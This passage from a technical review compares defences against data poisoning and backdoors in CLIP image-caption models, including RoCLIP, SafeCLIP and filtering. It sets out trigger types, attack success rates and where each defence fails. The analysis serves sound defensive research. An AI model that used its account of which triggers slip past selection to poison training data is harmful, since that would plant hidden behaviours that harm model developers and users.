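All 40 individual scores for ordinary CLIP and RoCLIP are identical to those in the RoCLIP paper, so they come from models trained for 24 epochs in batches of 512, with $K = 3$ for RoCLIP. OTCCLIP was trained for 32 epochs in batches of 256, and some of its lead may come from the longer training. The RoCLIP accuracies also come from different models than the attack success rates in the previous table.

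An ablation by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence because it changes only the matching. Replacing OTCCLIP's optimal transport with RoCLIP's matching lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 10.5% to 8.6% and linear-probe accuracy from 25.4% to 23.2%. Finer matching seems to recover some of the detail that substitute captions lose, though it can only choose among the captions in the pool.

In the same ablation, targeted poisoning succeeded 12.5% of the time with RoCLIP's matching, compared with the 56.25% that the team reports for RoCLIP itself. Most of OTCCLIP's advantage against that attack therefore seems to come from its added losses or training settings, and only a small part from optimal transport.

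Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and optimises the trigger to reduce the transport cost between poisoned images and their captions. The attack failed completely on both of the smaller datasets. They did not try it on web captions, which often describe things the image doesn't show.

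## SafeCLIP, which withholds the image-caption loss from risky pairs

RoCLIP still trains on the planted pairs in its ordinary epochs, and even one such epoch can be enough to hide them among the clean pairs. Yang and colleagues, who also developed RoCLIP, concluded that a defence has to keep the planted pairs out from the start. Their SafeCLIP, released in 2023 with a revised version published in 2024, applies the image-caption loss mainly to pairs that already match well. It trains on the images and captions of the other pairs separately, so the model has little chance to learn a false link between them.

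SafeCLIP is therefore a filter that works during training. Filter-and-retrain discards a suspect pair for good, whereas SafeCLIP still uses the image and the caption without the link between them, and may restore that link in a later epoch. Wrongly suspecting a clean pair does less harm this way, so SafeCLIP can be much stricter about which pairs it trusts. On CC3M, it starts by withholding the image-caption loss from more than 80% of the data, while Huang and colleagues filtered out 10%.

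### A warm-up that keeps images and captions apart

Training begins with five epochs of single-modality losses. The usual image loss pulls together the representations of two augmented copies of each image and pushes them away from those of other images in the batch. Photos of deer end up near other photos of deer, and a matching loss groups the captions in the same way. If an attacker has planted a deer photo with truck captions, the photo moves towards other deer photos and the captions move towards other truck captions, but neither loss pulls the photo and its captions together.

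Planted images can disrupt this grouping. Copies of one photo, or photos with the same patch, look so alike that they may form a cluster of their own and stay apart from other pictures of the same subjects. SafeCLIP therefore keeps a pool of image representations and another of caption representations, and replaces one of the two copies with its nearest neighbour in the pool:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}(i) = -\log\frac{\exp(\langle \text{nn}(z_i), z_i^{+}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle \text{nn}(z_i), z_k^{+}\rangle/\tau)}
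$$

$z_i$ represents an image or a caption, $z_i^{+}$ an augmented copy of it, and $\text{nn}(z_i)$ is the pool entry closest to $z_i$. For a street photo with a patch, that entry is probably another street scene, as long as the pool rarely contains a second patched image. A street-scene match becomes less likely as the poisoning rate rises.

After these five epochs, the similarity between an image and a caption does not yet show whether they match, because training has not linked the two encoders. SafeCLIP then trains for one epoch on every pair, including the poisoned ones, with the ordinary CLIP loss and a hundredth of the normal learning rate, which makes each update smaller. As in RoCLIP's early epochs, the clean pairs reinforce one another, so their images and captions become noticeably more similar. There are too few poisoned pairs for their similarity to rise much.

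### Selecting the safe set

SafeCLIP next computes the similarity $s_i$ between each image and its caption and fits a mixture of two bell curves to the results. The probability that pair $i$ belongs to the upper curve is

$$
p_i = \frac{\pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}
$$

where $\pi$ is the share of pairs under each curve, $\mu$ is its centre and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Pairs with $p_i$ above 0.9 form the safe set, and all the others are risky.

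Suppose the lower curve covers 70% of the pairs and centres on 0.10, the upper one covers 30% and centres on 0.30, and both have a standard deviation of 0.05. A pair with a similarity of 0.25 has a 96% probability of belonging to the upper curve, so it counts as safe. At 0.23 the probability is 83%, and the pair counts as risky even though it is probably a good match.

At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, poisoned pairs are too rare to shape the lower curve, so nearly all the risky pairs are clean ones whose captions fit their images less well.

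Yang and colleagues measured the safe set on datasets of three sizes with 0.05% poison. The last column shows the poisoning rate they report divided by 0.05%.

| Dataset | Safe set after warm-up | Reported poisoning rate | Share of the poison in the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 pairs from CC3M | 6.3% of pairs | 0.0018% | 3.5% |
| 1 million pairs from CC3M | 11.4% | 0.0004% | 0.75% |
| CC3M | 17.8% | 0.0006% | 1.2% |

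The reported rates seem to give the remaining poisoned pairs as a share of the whole dataset, not of the safe set. SafeCLIP also reports these rates for MSCOCO, which has 80,000 pairs, at three thresholds. As shares of all 80,000 pairs, they come to 2, 9 and 17 poisoned pairs. If they were shares of the safe set, the first would come to a fifth of a pair, which is impossible.

On that reading, about 18 of 1,500 poisoned pairs entered the safe set on CC3M, making up about 0.0034% of it. That is more than five times the reported figure but only a fifteenth of the original poisoning rate. Eighteen pairs is well below the 75 that gave Bansal and colleagues a working backdoor, but more than the three that Carlini and Terzis used for targeted poisoning, so the defence also depends on what happens after the selection.

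### Training on both sets

For the rest of the run, SafeCLIP adds two losses together:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeCLIP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{safe set, augmented}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}(\text{risky set})
$$

After each epoch, SafeCLIP ranks the pairs again and puts the best-matching ones in a new safe set, which grows by 1% of the dataset each time. A clean pair can enter as the model improves, and a pair already in the safe set can drop out.

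A planted pair that enters the safe set could become more likely to stay there, because the image-caption loss raises the similarity between its image and caption. Yang and colleagues expect such pairs to be few enough to drop out at the next ranking. One run in the 2023 version supports this, with the poisoning rate gradually falling from 0.018% after the warm-up to zero even as the safe set grew.

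The single-modality losses don't protect the model if every pair also gets the image-caption loss. Yang and colleagues tested that combination on a million pairs in the 2023 version of the paper. With 200 patched images, the backdoor worked 66.7% of the time, compared with 54.3% for ordinary training. With 500, it worked 63.3% of the time, compared with 100%. Targeted poisoning with the same combination succeeded in at least 87.5% of attempts. SafeCLIP reduced the backdoor to 0% in both cases and targeted poisoning to at most 6.25%.

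### Attack success on four datasets

For the 2024 version, the team trained a ResNet-50 for 48 epochs on CC3M, on a million pairs from CC3M, and on two smaller datasets captioned by paid annotators, MSCOCO and Visual Genome. The poisoning rate was 0.05% for targeted poisoning and the patch attack, and 0.15% for the other attacks. Each cell gives attack success for ordinary CLIP, then for SafeCLIP.

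| Attack | 1 million pairs from CC3M | CC3M | MSCOCO | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.75% → 0% | 93.75% → 0% | 62.5% → 0% | 62.5% → 0% |
| Patch | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 31.0% → 0% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Clean-label | 71.0% → 0% | 58.3% → 0% | 71.6% → 0% | 28.6% → 0% |
| Blended image | 99.3% → 0% | 100% → 0.3% | 95.3% → 2% | 90.3% → 5% |
| Warping | 96.3% → 0% | 96% → 0% | 7.6% → 0% | 18.6% → 0% |

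The results on web captions are the most relevant to a developer, and SafeCLIP stopped almost every attack there. Two of the results on the smaller sets are weak evidence because, even without a defence, the patch barely worked on Visual Genome and warping barely worked on MSCOCO. The blended image was the only trigger to keep any effect. Zhang and colleagues later measured 36.7% for it on MSCOCO, though with far more poison.

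Each targeted result covers 16 images, and no successes in 16 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 21%. Having no successes in 64 attempts across the four datasets lowers that upper limit to about 6%, if the attempts were independent.

The amount of poison in the targeted attacks is uncertain, as it was for RoCLIP. In the 2023 version, the researchers planted 500 captions for each of 16 images in a million pairs. They gave the poison rate as 0.05%, which is the rate per image. The total was 8,000 pairs, or 0.8%. If they counted the same way in 2024, the targeted attacks used much more poison than the stated rate suggests.

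RoCLIP, with matching every second epoch, also reduced the success rate of every attack to 0% on both web datasets. It did worse on Visual Genome, where targeted poisoning succeeded 37.5% of the time and the blended-image attack 9.6%. In the 2023 version, though, targeted poisoning succeeded against RoCLIP in 75% to 93.75% of attempts on the million pairs. Training length may explain part of the change, since the team trained for 32 epochs in 2023 and stopped RoCLIP after 24 in 2024.

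In a smaller test on a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), SafeCLIP also stopped targeted poisoning and the patch trigger with the same settings. In another small test, on MSCOCO, it stopped three attacks that combined the patch, warping and blended triggers.

### How the warm-up and the threshold affect the selection

Both versions of the paper vary the warm-up and measure how much of the poison still ranks among the best-matching pairs. The 2023 version counts the poison in the top 30% of the data, and the 2024 version counts it in the safe set.

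| Single-modality epochs | Slow CLIP epochs | Poison in the top 30% (2023) | Poison in the safe set (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.8% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0 | 27.5% | 12.28% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.8% | 6.8% |

Without the slow CLIP epoch, 27.5% of the poisoned pairs end up in the top 30%, close to what random selection would give. One slow epoch makes similarity informative, but after a second, the poisoned pairs already catch up with the clean ones in similarity. Five epochs of single-modality training are clearly better than one, but ten are only slightly better than five.

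The last row is less reliable than the others. Every other figure changed when the team changed the measure, but 6.8% appears in both versions, so it probably belongs only to the first version. The 0.09% for the standard warm-up is also lower than the 0.75% implied by the dataset comparison above.

The learning rate of the slow epoch seems to matter less than its length. SafeCLIP still reduced targeted poisoning to 0% on three datasets when the team raised the rate tenfold.

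The 0.9 threshold matters a great deal. Each cell below shows the share of all data that falls in the safe set, then the share of the poison that does, again calculated from the reported rates.

| Threshold | 1 million pairs from CC3M | MSCOCO | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.8% / 0% | 0.7% / 0% | 0.0% / 0% |
| 0.9 | 11.4% / 0.75% | 10.3% / 5% | 7.2% / 0% |
| 0.7 | 29.0% / 6.3% | 42.3% / 23% | 45.3% / 15% |
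| 0.5 | 45.2% / 12.5% | 62.7% / 43% | 65.6% / 38% |

The usable range of thresholds is narrow. At 0.95, Visual Genome has no safe pairs. At 0.5, the safe set on MSCOCO contains 63% of the data and 43% of the poison, which is only moderately better than chance. Yang and colleagues chose 0.9 after experiments in which they knew which pairs were poisoned. A defender can see only how many pairs a threshold admits, and has to trust that 0.9 will work on new data. It did work on all four datasets they tried.

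Growing the safe set slowly is safer than starting with a large one because the ranking improves with training. In a test on 100,000 pairs, enlarging the set by 5% of the data per epoch raised the success rate of targeted poisoning by 37.5 percentage points.

In the remaining ablations, with no single-modality loss on the risky pairs, targeted poisoning succeeded 12.5% of the time on each of three datasets. With the loss but without the nearest-neighbour pools, the success rate was 12.5% on the million web pairs and 25% on MSCOCO and Visual Genome. The plain single-modality loss was therefore worse than none on those last two datasets, which fits the worry that it clusters planted images together. But if these tests also used 16 images, the difference is only two images per dataset.

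### Poison whose captions are true

An attacker who knows the method could target the single-modality loss with clean-label poison. Yang and colleagues planted such poison in the million-pair dataset at rates up to 0.15%. SafeCLIP put 94.5% of the planted pairs in the risky set, and the trigger had no effect on a linear probe of the trained model.

The SafeCLIP paper presents the 94.5% of triggered pairs placed in the risky set as evidence that the selection works, but random selection would have placed 88.6% there. At a 0.15% poisoning rate, about 80 triggered pairs would have entered the safe set. Similarity does little to expose poisoned pairs whose captions match their images, which fits the results of Huang and colleagues for the same selection step. Augmentation and the nearest-neighbour pools probably provided most of the protection here.

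Huang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using a detector such as theirs to divide the data and a robust method to train on both parts. The detector would replace SafeCLIP's selection step, which ranked clean-label poison much less accurately in their tests, but they didn't try the combination.

### How much data never gets its captions back

The size of the safe set depends on the length of the run. If it starts at $m_0$ per cent of the data after $r$ warm-up epochs and grows by one point per epoch, its share in the last epoch, $T$, is

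$$
m_T = m_0 + (T - r)
$$

With $r = 5$ and the starting shares measured after warm-up, the following share of the data is still excluded from the image-caption loss in the last epoch.

| Epochs in the run | 1 million pairs from CC3M | CC3M |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 70% | 63% |
| 32 | 62% | 55% |
| 48 | 46% | 39% |
| 64 | 30% | 23% |

In the main CC3M experiment, 39% of the pairs were outside the safe set at the end. Some of them may have been in it earlier, so at most 39% never had image-caption training at the normal learning rate. Every pair had one epoch of CLIP training at a lower rate.

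SafeCLIP also did much less image-caption training than ordinary CLIP. Its safe set averaged about 39% of CC3M over 44 epochs, equivalent to about 17 passes through the full dataset, while ordinary CLIP made 48.

SafeCLIP starts by treating most pairs as risky whatever the poisoning rate. After warm-up with only 0.05% poison, it classed 82% of CC3M as risky. Zhang and colleagues object that it treats more than 70% of the clean data as harmful at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but that describes the start of training. The pairs still excluded from the image-caption loss at the end matter more. Their captions fit worst according to the model, so they probably include unusual subjects and uncommon words as well as bad captions. The similarity filter on CommonPool removed data about some groups of people at higher rates, and SafeCLIP's ranking could have a similar but milder effect, because the images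 and captions stay in training.

The growth rule has no stopping point, so a run of 88 epochs on CC3M would bring every pair into the safe set, including all the poisoned ones. Longer training uses more of the data but puts security at some risk, and a developer has to consider both when choosing the number of epochs.

### The effect on clean accuracy

Given how much image-caption training SafeCLIP withholds, it loses surprisingly little accuracy. These are the results on CC3M.

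| | Ordinary CLIP | SafeCLIP | RoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot ImageNet | 19.4% | 18.2% | 5.8% |
| Zero-shot, average of ten datasets | 17.6% | 18.6% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet linear probe | 33.2% | 34.3% | 21.8% |
| Linear probe, average of ten | 56.5% | 57.0% | 48.2% |

(The linear probes used only 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, which may be why they score well below the 49% in Huang and colleagues' experiments.)

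Yang and colleagues conclude that SafeCLIP does not harm performance. That is fair for the linear probe but slightly generous for zero-shot accuracy. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet drops by 1.2 points, which is about 6% of the model's accuracy and more than twice the half-point difference that chance would typically produce between two of Huang and colleagues' CC3M models.

The higher zero-shot average comes from three datasets with mostly broad categories. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points on CIFAR-10, 3.7 on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on Caltech-101. It fell by an average of 0.6 points on the other seven datasets, with the largest losses on food and pets, where the classes are harder to tell apart. Withholding captions is likely to hurt accuracy most on such classes.

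Augmentation probably explains much of the gain. In the RoCLIP ablation, augmentation alone raised linear-probe accuracy on both CIFAR datasets by more than ten points. Isolating how much withholding captions hurts performance would have required comparing SafeCLIP with CLIP trained on all the pairs with the same augmentation.

RoCLIP loses far more accuracy, but its model trained for half as many epochs. Longer training would presumably have raised its accuracy but weakened its protection. SafeCLIP can train for longer without weakening its protection, at least up to the lengths Yang and colleagues tried.

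### The 64-epoch run

Yang and colleagues extended training on the million pairs to 64 epochs to show that SafeCLIP can use more of the data. The success rates of targeted poisoning and the patch backdoor stayed at 0%.

| | Ordinary CLIP | SafeCLIP | SafeCLIP, 64 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot ImageNet | 9.6% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Zero-shot CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 39.7% | 43.1% |
| Zero-shot CIFAR-100 | 7.3% | 10.4% | 14.4% |
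| ImageNet linear probe | 22.2% | 24.5% | 28.7% |

The SafeCLIP paper says that 80% of the data was in the safe set by the end of training, but its growth rule gives a lower figure. Starting from 11.4% after five warm-up epochs, the safe set reaches about 70% at epoch 64, or 74% if the 64 epochs don't include the warm-up.

The 80% probably comes from the 2023 version of the method. In that version, the safe set started at a fixed 15% and the stated number of epochs excluded the warm-up, so the set would have reached 78% in the 64th epoch. The middle column's figures also suggest this, because they are identical to those Yang and colleagues published in 2023 for a 32-epoch run. Under the 2024 algorithm, about 30% of the pairs, not 20%, would be without the image-caption loss after 64 epochs.

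The ordinary CLIP figures are older still, matching those in the RoCLIP paper, whose models trained for 24 epochs. The three columns therefore seem to represent 24, 32 and 64 epochs, so some of SafeCLIP's lead over ordinary CLIP may come from longer training. The CC3M results better show how much performance the method sacrifices, because both models trained for 48 epochs there.

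## Filtering and robust training compared on the same poisoned data

The published results for filtering, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP mostly come from different attacks, datasets and training lengths, so putting one paper's figures next to another's doesn't show which approach is better. Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took nine poisoned versions of CC3M and trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on each in five ways:

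- with no defence
- with RoCLIP, which pairs images with substitute captions in some epochs
- with SafeCLIP, which withholds the image-caption loss from risky pairs
- with the ordinary CLIP loss, after removing the 10% of pairs that DAO scored as most suspicious
- on the same filtered data, with an added single-modality loss that uses nearest neighbours, much like the one in SafeCLIP

### Nine attacks, five ways of training

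Each cell gives zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, then attack success.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filtered | Filtered, with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 17.0% / 100.0% | 12.8% / 0.1% | 17.2% / 0.0% | 16.2% / 0.0% | 17.4% / 0.0% |
| Clean-label patch | 17.1% / 95.0% | 12.7% / 0.0% | 17.0% / 19.9% | 16.7% / 0.0% | 17.5% / 0.0% |
| Colour filter | 16.7% / 78.7% | 12.5% / 14.6% | 16.7% / 54.5% | 16.1% / 9.6% | 17.4% / 0.3% |
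| Warping | 16.2% / 83.8% | 12.6% / 13.4% | 17.4% / 9.4% | 16.7% / 0.5% | 17.6% / 0.1% |
| Blended image | 16.8% / 75.9% | 12.2% / 51.4% | 17.6% / 53.6% | 15.8% / 0.6% | 17.5% / 0.0% |
| Striped pattern | 16.3% / 67.3% | 12.3% / 48.2% | 16.5% / 68.7% | 16.4% / 0.2% | 17.6% / 0.1% |
| Three triggers, one target | 16.5% / 79.5% | 12.8% / 2.0% | 16.8% / 32.6% | 16.7% / 0.6% | 17.9% / 0.1% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 16.2% / 74.7% | 12.2% / 13.9% | 17.1% / 30.9% | 16.4% / 15.0% | 17.6% / 0.2% |
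| Targeted poisoning | 16.8% / 100.0% | 15.2% / 100.0% | 17.2% / 100.0% | 16.3% / 0.0% | 17.7% / 0.0% |

RoCLIP's accuracy was about four points lower than the undefended models' in each of the eight backdoor runs, a drop of about a quarter. It stopped both patch attacks, but the blended-image and striped-pattern attacks still succeeded about half the time.

SafeCLIP's nine models averaged 17.1% accuracy, compared with 16.6% for the undefended ones. But three triggers still worked more than half the time, and SafeCLIP made no difference against the striped pattern. The attacker had planted those triggers in about 0.1% of the pairs, less than the 0.15% that Yang and colleagues allow for backdoors, so SafeCLIP failed under conditions it was meant to handle.

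SafeCLIP fails mostly because its selection step ranks poisoned samples poorly. In Huang and colleagues' detection tests, that step had an AUC of 83% to 86% for the patch and warping triggers, and SafeCLIP kept attack success below 10% for both. For the colour filter and the blended image, the AUC was 46% and 57%, close to chance. The clean-label patch is an exception, because its attack success was only 19.9% despite an AUC of 47%. Augmentation may explain this, since cropping and blurring probably damage a small patch more than a pattern that covers the whole image.

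The colour-filter attack and the multi-target attack still partly worked after plain filtering. With the extra loss, no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time.

### The extra loss and SafeCLIP's lead in accuracy

SafeCLIP was more accurate than plain filtering in all nine runs, by 0.7 points on average. Some or all of this gain may come from SafeCLIP's single-modality loss, which the plain filtered model lacks and which improves a model even when the data is clean. The gap therefore doesn't show that a developer who chooses filtering for safety must give up accuracy.

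Yang and colleagues measured this effect when they tested a similar loss, without nearest neighbours, for comparison with RoCLIP. On 100,000 poisoned pairs, adding it to ordinary CLIP training raised linear-probe accuracy from 62.1% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.4% to 43.2% on CIFAR-100.

Huang and colleagues added the extra loss to the filtered models to make the comparison fairer. With it, the filtered models averaged 17.6%, half a point more than SafeCLIP. The difference ranged from 0.1 points in SafeCLIP's favour to 1.1 points in favour of filtering. The nine datasets are almost identical apart from the poison, so the runs are close to repeats of one experiment, and filtering's lead in eight of them is probably real. But the lead is small, so the choice between the methods in this experiment depends on security, where the gap is very large.

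The comparison is still not exact. SafeCLIP applies the single-modality loss only to its risky pairs and trains its safe pairs with augmentation. It also does much less image-caption training. If it ran for the same 30 epochs as the other models, its safe set would have grown to only about 43% of the data by the end. It still matched ordinary CLIP, which suggests that the extra loss and the augmentation make up for training on many fewer captions.

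The table also lacks a model trained on clean, unfiltered data with the extra loss. Without that control, we can't tell from the 17.6% whether filtering lowers performance, because the extra loss could have made up for any drop. The loss added 1.2 points to the filtered models. If it added as much to the undefended ones, they would reach 17.8%, so a rough estimate is that filtering lowers performance by about a quarter of a point.

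### How the extra loss removes what the filter missed

The extra loss also made filtering more secure, probably because filtering had already made the poison rare. The loss matches each image with its nearest neighbour in a pool of other images. After filtering, at most about 87 of the 2,300 colour-filtered pairs remained, or one in 24,000 pairs, so a pool of 20,000 images would contain about one. A street photo with the colour filter would then nearly always match an ordinary street photo, and the image encoder would learn to ignore the colour filter.

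On the unfiltered data, the same pool would contain about 20 colour-filtered images. Some of them would match one another, and the loss could then strengthen the trigger as a shared feature. SafeCLIP is designed to avoid this clustering problem.

If the extra loss used the usual image augmentations, those augmentations would also have helped against this trigger, because random colour shifts train the encoder to represent an image similarly when its tone changes.

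The nearest-neighbour loss is unlikely to be enough without the filter. In the test on 100,000 pairs, the version without nearest neighbours left the patch backdoor at 49%, the same as ordinary training. SafeCLIP uses nearest neighbours, and the colour-filter backdoor still worked 54.5% of the time. The table has no run that trains with the nearest-neighbour loss on all the poisoned data, which would have separated the loss's effect from the filter's.

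### How far to trust the head-to-head test

Huang and colleagues designed the filter that performed best, and they also chose the settings for the two methods it was compared with. They may not have run RoCLIP exactly as its developers intended. They say RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both use single-modality losses, but the RoCLIP algorithm that Yang and colleagues published has none, so either that description is wrong or Huang and colleagues tested a different version.

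RoCLIP's accuracy under targeted poisoning is also odd. In the eight backdoor runs it ranged from 12.2% to 12.8%, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. In the targeted run it was 15.2%, more than ten standard deviations above the backdoor average. Replacing 230 pairs out of 2.3 million can't raise accuracy that much, so the targeted run probably had different settings. For example, using substitute captions in fewer epochs would raise accuracy and weaken protection, which could also explain why RoCLIP failed completely in this run.

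### One target image against sixteen

Huang and colleagues found that targeted poisoning succeeded 100% of the time against both robust methods, whereas Yang and colleagues found 0% for both on CC3M. The two groups counted differently, which explains part of the contradiction. Huang and colleagues added one image to the training data with captions about bananas, so each percentage in that row of the table seems to be based on whether the model misclassified that single image. Yang and colleagues used 16 images.

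Huang and colleagues' single image also appeared with more planted captions, about 230 at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, compared with 50 for each of the 16 images in RoCLIP's main test. That test used substitute captions every third epoch, and the model still misclassified two of the images. If Huang and colleagues used the same schedule, the extra repetition could explain why RoCLIP failed.

Repetition doesn't explain why RoCLIP failed in its stronger setting, which uses substitute captions every second epoch, or why SafeCLIP failed. Yang and colleagues tested that RoCLIP setting with up to 5,000 planted captions per image, and no attack succeeded. The 2023 version of SafeCLIP was tested with 500 per image, and at most one image in 16 ended up in the wrong class.

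SafeCLIP may have failed by chance. If one image in 16 gets past it, a test with one image has a 6% chance of choosing such an image. Chance isn't much less likely just because both methods failed, since both faced the same kind of attack and some images are easier to poison than others. Another possibility is that SafeCLIP's selection step let too many copies through. Its AUC for this attack was 82%, about the same as for the patch, but targeted poisoning needs far fewer copies to succeed.

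Zhang and colleagues retested both methods on a million pairs, with enough targets to measure success rates in sixteenths. Targeted poisoning succeeded 56.25% of the time against RoCLIP and 6.25% against SafeCLIP. This supports the doubts about RoCLIP, but the evidence that SafeCLIP fails completely still comes from one image.

The evidence that filtering works against targeted poisoning also comes from one image, but the detection results support it. SLOF, a score closely related to DAO, caught 95% of the copies while discarding only 0.06% of the clean pairs, so discarding 10% of the pairs should remove nearly all the copies.

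### Why RoCLIP's accuracy differs so much between papers

RoCLIP reduces the model's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by a quarter in Huang and colleagues' test and by more than two thirds in the SafeCLIP paper. The three experiments below differ in dataset, training length and how often RoCLIP used substitute captions. Huang and colleagues' figures are for the patch attack.

| Experiment | Training pairs | Substitute captions | Epochs, CLIP / RoCLIP | CLIP | RoCLIP | Share of accuracy lost |
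|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoCLIP test | 1 million | every third epoch | 24 / 24 | 9.6% | 6.6% | 31% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | not given in their settings | 30 / 30 | 17.0% | 12.8% | 25% |
| SafeCLIP's comparison with RoCLIP | about 3 million | every second epoch | 48 / 24 | 19.4% | 5.8% | 70% |

The frequency of substitute captions probably matters most. Yang and colleagues tested two frequencies on a million pairs with the same number of epochs. Ordinary CLIP's zero-shot accuracy averaged 21.1% across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101 and Caltech-101. RoCLIP averaged 19.1% with substitute captions every third epoch, a relative loss of 9%, and 12.2% with substitutes every second epoch, a relative loss of 42%.

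The SafeCLIP paper used the more frequent setting on CC3M, and RoCLIP lost 56% on the same four datasets. The further increase from 42% could come from ordinary CLIP training for twice as many epochs. The 70% loss on ImageNet therefore combines the effects of the method and of shorter training.

RoCLIP also gained little from more data at the more frequent setting. With the same number of epochs, increasing the training data from one million pairs to about three million raised its average over the four datasets only from 12.2% to 14.5%. This is worrying for anyone hoping to use that setting on a much larger dataset, although the result comes from one model at each size.

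Huang and colleagues' figure is close to the original, which suggests that they matched captions every third epoch or less often. RoCLIP is therefore likely to lower zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by roughly a quarter to a third at its default setting, and by considerably more at the setting its developers recommend for heavy poisoning.

The papers disagree less about SafeCLIP. It lost 1.2 points in its developers' CC3M test and gained 0.4 in Huang and colleagues'. Different learning rates or augmentation of the baseline might explain the difference. Training length doesn't, because the shorter run in Huang and colleagues' test should have left SafeCLIP with fewer captions and lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' SafeCLIP figures on ImageNet and the two CIFAR datasets all match those SafeCLIP's developers had already published, so they add no independent evidence.

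### Defences do best in their developers' own tests

The three groups that tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on web captions got quite different attack success rates. In the table, "own" refers to the CC3M tests by Yang and colleagues, who developed both methods, and "retest" to the million-pair experiment by Zhang and colleagues. "Huang" is the head-to-head test.

| Attack | RoCLIP, own | RoCLIP, retest | RoCLIP, Huang | SafeCLIP, own | SafeCLIP, retest | SafeCLIP, Huang |
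|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0% | 11.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Clean-label | 0% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Blended image | 0% | 23.7% | 51.4% | 0.3% | 5.5% | 53.6% |
| Warping | 0% | 26.3% | 13.4% | 0% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| Targeted poisoning | 0% | 56.3% | 100.0% | 0% | 6.3% | 100.0% |

Neither method did better in another group's test than in its developers' own. The amount of poison explains some of this. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the pairs in their backdoor attacks, compared with 0.05% to 0.15% in the developers' tests. But Huang and colleagues poisoned no more than about 0.1%, and the blended-image attack succeeded more often in their test than in either of the others.

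The triggers may differ even when they have the same name. Huang and colleagues blended a picture of Hello Kitty into each image, while Yang and colleagues describe invisible triggers as patterned noise or deformation. A recognisable cartoon probably survives blurring and cropping better than faint noise does. If so, protection against one blended trigger is weak evidence of protection against another.

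The same caution applies to filtering, since Huang and colleagues' detector did far worse when Li and colleagues tested it on a small dataset. Filtering's advantage in the head-to-head test is much larger than the usual differences between papers, but the result would be more convincing if an outside group had repeated the experiment.

### Tests on a pretrained model in 2026

A newer set of tests seems to reverse the ranking of the two robust methods. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) took the ResNet-50 that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs and trained it further on 500,000 CC3M pairs, of which they had poisoned 1,500 (0.3%). They wanted to show that their own attack survives existing defences, so they had an interest in the defences looking weak, but no reason to favour either RoCLIP or SafeCLIP.

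The table shows six of their attacks. For each model, it gives zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, then attack success. The last column gives the share of poisoned pairs that DAO flagged in a separate detection test.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Poison flagged by DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% / – | 58.3% / – | 20.9% / – | – |
| Patch | 58.7% / 97.0% | 57.9% / 91.1% | 19.3% / 0.1% | 78.3% |
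| Blended image | 58.7% / 99.6% | 58.0% / 88.8% | 17.4% / 0.0% | 94.3% |
| Warping | 58.4% / 98.4% | 58.0% / 63.5% | 17.4% / 0.0% | 93.3% |
| Striped pattern | 58.5% / 89.5% | 57.9% / 52.2% | 16.5% / 0.0% | 88.2% |
| BadCLIP | 58.6% / 98.8% | 57.9% / 90.1% | 16.3% / 0.1% | 72.8% |
| BadCLIP++ | 58.9% / 100.0% | 57.0% / 97.1% | 15.2% / 0.4% | 68.4% |

SafeCLIP blocked every attack, but its models classified only 15% to 21% of ordinary images correctly. RoCLIP preserved nearly all of the accuracy, but most of the backdoors still worked. Liang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy makes SafeCLIP impractical.

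That conclusion depends on which weights each method started from. The paper lists ten epochs, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of one millionth for both methods, but not the starting weights. RoCLIP must have started from OpenAI's model or a poisoned version of it, because training from scratch on 500,000 pairs can't produce 58% accuracy.

SafeCLIP can't have started from random weights under those settings either. Ordinary CLIP reached only 9.6% after 24 epochs on a million pairs, so ten slow epochs on half as many would not reach 20.9%. SafeCLIP could have started from OpenAI's model and lost about two thirds of its accuracy, or from a model trained on something like CC3M, where SafeCLIP normally reaches about 18%. In the second case, the two methods had different starting points, so the accuracy gap doesn't show which one does more harm.

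If SafeCLIP did start from OpenAI's model, the damage probably came from the warm-up, which trains the two encoders separately. Zero-shot classification depends on the link between the encoders, which a pretrained model can lose during this step and a new model does not yet have. Bansal and colleagues saw the same kind of forgetting when they trained a model with single-modality losses alone. A backdoor also links images to captions, so forgetting in SafeCLIP could partly explain its near-zero attack success.

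RoCLIP's poor results are similarly ambiguous. Liang and colleagues ran some of the other training defences on models that already had the backdoor. If they did the same with RoCLIP, they tested whether it could remove a backdoor, although its developers designed it to prevent one. RoCLIP's substitute captions would probably reinforce a backdoor that the model had already learned.

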